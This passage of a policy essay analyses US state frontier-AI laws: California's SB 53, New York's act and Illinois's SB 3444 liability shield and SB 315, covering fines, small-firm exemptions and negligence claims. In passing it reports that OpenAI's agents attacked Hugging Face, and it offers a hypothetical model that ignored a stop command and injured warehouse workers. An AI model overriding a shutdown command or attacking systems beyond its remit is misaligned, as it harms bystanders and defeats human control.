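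Customers don't appear to have left. The Axios revenue figure for late September was well above the more than $40 billion reported elsewhere in mid-August, a month after the attack. New products probably explain much of the rise, and the reports may measure revenue differently, so some cautious customers could have left without it showing in the total. Still, the threat of losing customers over safety is weak for a company growing this fast, unless the failure harms the customers themselves.

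The prospect of stricter rules is a stronger deterrent. After the summer's incidents, Governor Newsom signed the two audit bills and an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, and Bonta joined attorneys general from both parties in urging Congress to regulate large developers. A developer might spend millions on safety to avoid a law that could delay its releases. But if one company's accident leads to stricter rules for the whole industry, each company has less reason to pay for precautions than if it alone faced the consequences.

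### Exemptions and smaller fines in the same negotiations

Exempting a start-up changes neither the fine OpenAI faces for a violation nor what OpenAI gains from one. The fact that the exemptions and the fines both became more lenient at about the same time therefore doesn't show that the exemptions weakened the fines. Exemptions may slightly increase the chance that OpenAI pays a fine, since an attorney general can watch each company more closely when there are eight than when there are eighty.

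Exempting small firms also removes the best argument for low fines. Critics of New York's 2025 act warned that a $1 million penalty could ruin a start-up. If a law covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a maximum fine of $10 million is less than 2 percent of any covered company's annual revenue. Legislators worried only about small firms could have raised the exemption threshold and kept the larger fine.

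California's drafting history also suggests that exempting smaller firms did not require lowering the maximum fine. The July 2025 version of SB 53 already combined a revenue test with a $10 million maximum. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the higher revenue threshold and the lower maximum as separate September changes.

New York's 2025 bill likewise combined exemptions with fines of up to $30 million. The fines fell mainly because Governor Hochul asked for California's wording, not because the act exempted more firms. New York's maximum fine for repeat violations is still higher than California's.

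Industry groups had their own reasons to oppose the fines. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53 outright. The California Chamber of Commerce and the two trade groups that had joined it in calling a $1 million fine excessive opposed the bill unless the legislature amended it. These groups represent large companies as well as small ones. Anthropic, which expected to be covered, supported the bill.

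The sponsors presented SB 53 as a workable compromise. Wiener said it would show "that safety does not stifle success", and the Senate had passed an earlier version 37 to 0. Governor Newsom had written in his veto of SB 1047 that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable", which is hard to reconcile with a maximum fine of $1 million for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on one model. He objected mainly to which models SB 1047 covered, so his veto message does not explain why the fines had to be reduced.

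The exemptions may still have helped the sponsors pass any fines at all. SB 1047 had large fines and no revenue test, and start-ups and investors campaigned against it alongside the large companies. SB 53 spared small firms, so many of them had less reason to oppose it. The two bills differ in too many other ways to tell how much the exemptions mattered.

A legislature could raise the fines without changing the exemptions. A maximum fine of 1 percent of annual revenue would be about $5 million for a developer just above the threshold and $700 million for one with $70 billion in revenue. It would still apply only to the violations the law lists, so a developer that kept a weak promise and caused harm would owe no fine.

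## Negligence, lawsuits and proposals to shield developers from them

The frontier acts do not change an injured person's right to sue. That right comes from tort law, the mostly judge-made law that requires people to pay for injuries they wrongfully cause. Tort law has no revenue test or compute threshold, so a victim can bring the same claim against OpenAI, a start-up with six employees or a university. A 2026 Illinois bill would have limited such claims against developers of the biggest models, rather than against small developers.

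### What an injured person has to prove

Most claims over accidental harm from AI would be for negligence. The claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that its carelessness caused the injury, and that the law awards damages for that kind of loss. Each point has to be more likely true than not.

In the earlier example of a start-up whose model ignored a command to stop and hurt three warehouse workers, duty is easy to establish because the model was directing robots around people, which made injuries foreseeable. Duty is harder to establish when a stranger misuses a model. If a criminal uses one to attack a hospital, the patients never dealt with the developer, and courts are reluctant to hold a company responsible for someone else's crime. In 2001, New York's highest court ruled that handgun makers did not owe people shot with illegally obtained guns a duty to take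 reasonable care in marketing. The patients could reply that an AI company, unlike a gun maker, can monitor its users and cut them off. That argument fails if the developer has published the model's weights.

To decide whether a developer took reasonable care, courts often use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of the accident that it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. Nobody will have exact numbers for a frontier model, and there is no settled standard for testing one, so a claimant would probably compare the developer with its competitors. The frameworks that large developers publish would help with this, even in a suit against a small firm that does not have to write one. Such comparisons are not conclusive. In 1932 Hand's court held a tugboat company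 responsible for lacking radios that would have warned its crews of a storm, although most of its competitors had none either.

Causation may be the hardest part. Suppose a developer skips a $1 million safeguard that would have cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 1 percent to 0.6 percent. The safeguard would have prevented $4 million of expected harm, so skipping it was negligent. But if the accident happens, the chance that the safeguard would have prevented it is only

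(1 − 0.6) / 1 = 40 percent.

That is less likely than not, so the victims lose if the rule is applied strictly. Negligence law then gives the developer no financial reason to buy a safeguard that was worth four times its price. Victims have a stronger case if they can show that several missing safeguards together would have more than halved the risk.

Claimants also face difficulty getting evidence. The developer holds the test results and the records of what its model did, but a claimant must already know enough to file a plausible complaint before a court will order the company to hand them over. If a criminal ran an open-weight model on his own computer, the developer has no record of what the model did. The developer can also argue that the criminal would have got the same help from another model.

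Plaintiffs cannot recover some losses in a negligence suit even when they prove everything else. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that businesses near a large gas leak could not recover lost income from the gas company in negligence, because the leak had not injured them or damaged their property. A shop that closed for a week because an AI agent took down its payment provider would face the same objection.

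The lawsuits that have made the most progress avoid many of these problems. *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026) reports that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, told senators that at least seven families had sued AI companies after their children's suicides. In those cases the company's own chatbot talked to the victim, and the conversations can often be recovered. A federal judge in Florida let one such suit, against Character.AI, proceed in 2025. Senator Sue Rezin told the Illinois hearing that several families had settled out of court, which compensates them but leaves no ruling for later claimants to cite.

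### Universities as defendants

Private universities such as Cornell are attractive defendants because they can pay damages. A small start-up may have too little money to be worth suing. A researcher who published a model's weights would argue that publication was reasonable because other scientists needed them, and perhaps that it was protected speech. A court would weigh these arguments, but neither is an exemption.

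Public universities have more protection under much older rules about suing a state. Claims for damages against the State University of New York go to the state's Court of Claims, where a judge decides without a jury. Illinois has a similar court for claims against the University of Illinois and generally caps its tort awards at $2 million. If a university's model injured 40 people, such a cap could affect them far more than anything in the frontier acts.

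### How the duty of care left the statutes

Earlier bills would have put a duty of care into the frontier laws themselves. SB 1047, as California's legislature passed it in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to keep their models from posing unreasonable risks of critical harm. Senator Wiener had softened the standard from "reasonable assurance" that August. A court judging a developer's care could have considered the quality of its safety protocol and how it compared with other developers' protocols, but neither would have been decisive. Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* describes liability for catastrophic harm as SB 1047's most controversial provision, and SB 53 has no equivalent.

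New York's 2025 text came closer to becoming an enforceable duty. It banned the deployment of unreasonably risky models and required large developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards" against that risk, according to Counsel Stack's *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*. They also had to record their safety tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and keep the records for five years after the model was withdrawn. Counsel Stack says this text took effect on 19 March 2026. On 27 March, Governor Hochul signed the amendment that replaced it, so the ban appears to have been in effect for eight days, and nobody is known to have used it.

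Under ordinary negligence law, a victim can sue only after being hurt, but these duties would have let New York's attorney general act against a dangerous release before anyone was hurt. The small firms and universities that the 2025 text exempted would not have owed these duties, so the 2026 rewrite did not weaken the deterrence they face, though it reduced the pressure on the largest developers.

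Illinois made a similar change. The *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (SB 3261) would have forbidden a large frontier developer to use or deploy a model that posed unreasonable catastrophic risk, even if the model never left the company. It also required each developer to write a safety plan such that, "if successfully implemented, it would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk", so a vague plan could have broken the law. Illinois eventually passed SB 315, which has neither rule.

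"Due care" now appears only in the legislative findings of these laws, which create no duty that anyone can enforce.

### New York's clauses on other laws and other culprits

Section 1424 of New York's act makes its duties "cumulative" with those under other laws, so a developer cannot claim that publishing everything the act requires satisfies its duty of care. The developer can show a jury its framework as evidence that it was careful, and the claimant can argue that the framework was too weak.

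The act may also help claimants. New York courts can treat the violation of a state statute as negligence in itself if the statute sets a specific standard of conduct to protect people like the claimant. If a developer skipped a test it had promised in its framework and someone was then hurt, that person could argue that this rule applies. The developer would point to section 1427, under which the act creates no private right of action "associated with violations". The claimant would reply that the right to sue for negligence predates the act and that section 1424 preserves it. Even if the court rejected the claimant's argument, the broken promise could still be useful evidence of negligence.

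The exemptions make some lawsuits harder to win. A small developer or an exempt university has no duty to write a framework, so a claimant cannot accuse it of breaking that part of the act. The claimant has to prove carelessness without relying on such a breach, and has fewer documents to use as evidence.

Section 1427 also preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that "another person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. Defendants could already do this under general law, and small developers still can, although the clause does not mention them. The clause mainly stops a claimant from arguing that the act makes the developer liable for any catastrophe involving its model.

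A defendant can owe much less if others share the fault. In most New York injury cases, a defendant that bears half the fault or less owes only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Suppose a cyberattack disables a hospital's equipment, leaving an injured patient with $1 million in medical bills and $10 million in damages for pain. The jury puts 30 percent of the fault on the model's developer and 70 percent on the hospital, which had ignored a known flaw. The patient can collect the whole $1 million from the developer but only $3 million of the $10 million. If the other party at fault is a hacker whom the patient could not find despite a diligent search, the court can leave the hacker out when it divides the fault, and the developer may then owe everything.

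### What SB 3444 would have done

Senator Bill Cunningham, a Chicago Democrat, filed SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in Illinois on 4 February 2026. The bill would create a liability shield, a rule that bars lawsuits for harm if the developer meets certain conditions. Under section 10, a developer "shall not be held liable for critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly, published a safety and security protocol, followed that protocol before releasing the model, and published a transparency report at the time of release.

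A harm counted as critical if it killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or if it caused property damage of $1 billion or more. It had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model doing something, without meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it. The wording covered every kind of claim, so it would have barred negligence suits and also product-liability suits, where the claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness in the usual way.

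The conditions were easy to meet:

- The protocol had to contain only a "high-level summary" of matters such as testing and cybersecurity. The bill set no minimum for the tests.
- A developer had to describe how it would monitor a released model, but it kept the shield if it then failed to do so, because it had to follow the protocol only "prior to the release".
- It did not have to publish either document if it foresaw no material difference in capabilities or risks from a frontier model it had already evaluated in a similar way. A series of small upgrades could therefore have kept the shield without any new paperwork.
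- A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's code of practice or by giving a federal agency access to its models for evaluation.
- Compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework counted as well, so a company that followed SB 53 could have claimed the shield on that basis.

The threshold for critical harm could also have let a developer owe less when more people died. If a developer's negligence killed 99 people and their families each won $5 million, the company would owe $495 million. If it killed 100, the company would owe nothing unless it had been reckless or had not met the shield's conditions. The bill did not specify which side had to prove recklessness.

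Illinois cannot decide what a California court awards to victims in California under California law. After a disaster that hurt people in many states, the shield would therefore have mainly affected claims governed by Illinois law.

### Which developers the shield covered

SB 3444 had no revenue test. It covered anyone who had trained, or begun to train, an AI model with either more than 10^26 operations or a computing cost above $100 million. The model did not have to be general-purpose, so a very expensive drug-discovery model could have qualified. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, mentions only the cost test and relays a list of companies the bill would cover, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta.

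The table compares defendants whose carelessness causes the same catastrophe in Illinois.

| Defendant | Subject to the main fines in SB 315 | Negligence claim under present law | Negligence claim under SB 3444 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large frontier developer | Yes | Yes | Barred if it met the conditions |
| Start-up with a frontier model and $80 million in revenue | No | Yes | Barred if it met the conditions |
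| Start-up whose model used 10^25 operations and cost $10 million | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Private university with a model of the same size | No | Yes | Allowed |
| Hospital that uses another company's frontier model | No | Yes | Allowed |

A small-business exemption relieves the firms with the least money, but this shield would have relieved the developers of the most expensive models. Nearly all of those developers are rich, so victims would have been unable to sue the companies that could have paid them. A start-up that spent $10 million on its model would have remained liable for the same harm, although it could have paid only a fraction of the damages.

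Businesses that use AI, such as hospitals and warehouses, would also have had no negligence claim against the developer if a model's failure harmed them. If their patients or customers sued them, they might have had to pay for a fault that lay mostly with the developer.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the two bills

Cutinello describes SB 3444 as "an initiative of OpenAI". In April, OpenAI said it supported "approaches like this" because they reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses in Illinois use the technology. Tolomia reports that Caitlin Niedermeyer, testifying for the company, also argued against a patchwork of inconsistent state rules. One part of the bill matched an earlier OpenAI request. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI (2025) had urged California to give credit for the EU code and for federal testing agreements, though only toward compliance with state rules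 and not as immunity from lawsuits.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). That description is too strong, because developers would still have been liable for reckless acts and for any harm below the threshold. Anthropic backed Senator Mary Edly-Allen's SB 3261, which contained the ban on unreasonably risky models. SB 3261 would also have required safety plans from chatbot companies with at least $25 million in revenue. According to Munis, it would have made developers liable when a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. It exempted smaller frontier developers from its main duties and also exempted accredited universities doing academic research, regardless of location.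 These exemptions resembled New York's, but the requirements for the largest companies were much heavier than New York's.

Legal experts strongly criticized SB 3444. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, told Munis that it was "pretty indefensible" to give developers almost complete protection in exchange for so little. Weil has worked with lawmakers on bills to increase AI developers' liability, so his opposition is unsurprising, but the bill's text supports his description. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities usually pay for the harm they cause regardless of fault. The law treats blasting with explosives this way, but courts have not put AI development in that category. Ordinary negligence is therefore a better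 comparison, and the bill would have left developers with much less liability than that too.

Other Illinois bills would have increased liability. The day after Cunningham filed SB 3444, Edly-Allen introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), which would have let people sue developers over defective design and inadequate warnings. At the April hearing, a software industry group objected to a similar bill that defined AI as a product, arguing that liability for the ideas an AI produces would violate the First Amendment.

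In May, OpenAI backed away from the shield. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reprints a report by Transformer that quotes Niedermeyer's written testimony to the Illinois Senate that week: "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". She wrote that OpenAI had supported the bill as a step towards common national standards, and that some people had taken its silence on the shield for an endorsement. According to the same report, OpenAI and Anthropic had also endorsed SB 315.

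The explanation is hard to accept because SB 3444 contained little to support besides the shield. The shield was the bill's first operative clause, and nearly everything else set the conditions for getting it. Developers had to publish a protocol only if they wanted the protection. Still, the reversal had practical value, because SB 315 imposes real duties on OpenAI and does not limit victims' claims.

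OpenAI continued to support state safety laws after its agents attacked Hugging Face. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that an expert suspected OpenAI of backing SB 53 partly to hinder competitors. That would be a weak strategy against start-ups, because SB 53's revenue test exempts them from most of the act. Shielding developers of expensive models from lawsuits would have been a better way to gain an advantage over start-ups.

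Transformer describes SB 315 as the new form of SB 3261. The enacted law looks more like SB 3312, a third bill by Edly-Allen, because both have developers report incidents to the state's emergency management agency. Whichever bill it came from, SB 315 dropped the duty of care, the provisions on children and the university exemption. According to Crowell & Moring, it passed the House unanimously and the Senate almost unanimously.

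SB 3444 never reached a vote. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), senators extended its deadline three times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. BillTrack50 listed no later action as of July. The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless senators revive it. Cunningham later spoke for a package of AI protections that the Illinois Senate Democrats passed.

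### The best case for a conditional shield

The idea of shielding developers from lawsuits will probably come back. In an article reposted on the California State Senate's *In The News*, Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Carnegie paper on regulating companies instead of models, called a federal standard that shields developers from most liability the "lowest-hanging fruit" for the industry to rally behind. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, a narrower version introduced in Congress in June 2025, would protect developers when professionals such as doctors use their tools, if the developers publish detailed specifications and have not been reckless.

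Defenders can reasonably argue for some kind of shield. Juries judge precautions after a disaster, when the danger looks obvious, so even a careful company might lose. A company that fears this might withhold a useful model or spend heavily on paperwork meant to impress juries. A shield also gives developers a reason to publish safety information without the state having to catch and fine those who don't. That incentive could influence small developers, whom the fines in the current acts do not cover.

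Congress accepted a similar argument for vaccines in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. It restricted claims against them but also created a fund, paid for by a tax on each dose, to compensate injured patients. SB 3444 had no such fund, and there is little sign that lawsuits are driving companies away from frontier AI.

An example shows when a shield helps. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $2 billion in harm, and its developer is rich enough to pay. Spending $10 million on care would cut that chance to 0.2 percent. After an accident, a court would hold a careless developer liable 60 percent of the time and wrongly hold a careful one liable 25 percent of the time. Publishing the documents would cost $1 million.

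| | With care | Without care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of care | $10 million | Nothing |
| Expected harm to others | $4 million | $20 million |
| Expected damages under negligence law | $1 million | $12 million |
| Developer's total cost under negligence law | $11 million | $12 million |
| Developer's total cost under SB 3444 | $11 million | $1 million |

In this example, the developer takes care under negligence law because doing so is $1 million cheaper than not. Under SB 3444, it publishes the documents and does not take care. The total cost to everyone of care, publication and harm rises from $14 million to $21 million. The certainty that defenders value is worth $1 million to a careful developer, while a careless one saves $12 million in damages.

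The exception for recklessness would make care the cheaper choice again only if courts found the careless developer reckless more than half the time. A developer that had worked out these figures and skipped the care anyway might well be reckless. One that never investigated the danger would have a better defence, because recklessness depends on what the developer knew, while negligence also covers what it should have known. The shield would therefore have given developers a reason not to investigate dangers too closely.

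The shield looks better under different assumptions. Claims over AI harm are hard to win, so suppose courts hold a careless developer liable only 30 percent of the time. Its expected damages are then $6 million, less than the cost of care, so it skips the care with or without a shield. The shield would not reduce safety, and the public would get the documents, but victims would lose $6 million in expected compensation.

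The case for a shield is strongest if courts cannot tell careful developers from careless ones. If they hold both liable 60 percent of the time, a careful developer's total cost is $12.4 million and a careless one's is $12 million, so negligence law discourages care. If a shield protected only developers whose care an outside expert had verified, at a cost of $1 million, the careful developer's total cost would fall to $11 million and care would be worthwhile again.

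A liability shield has to depend on whether the developer took care, but SB 3444's depended on documents. Illinois's new audits would not be enough to support a shield, because they check a developer against its own framework. SB 3261 would have given auditors a standard to apply, because it required a plan to be good enough to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk.
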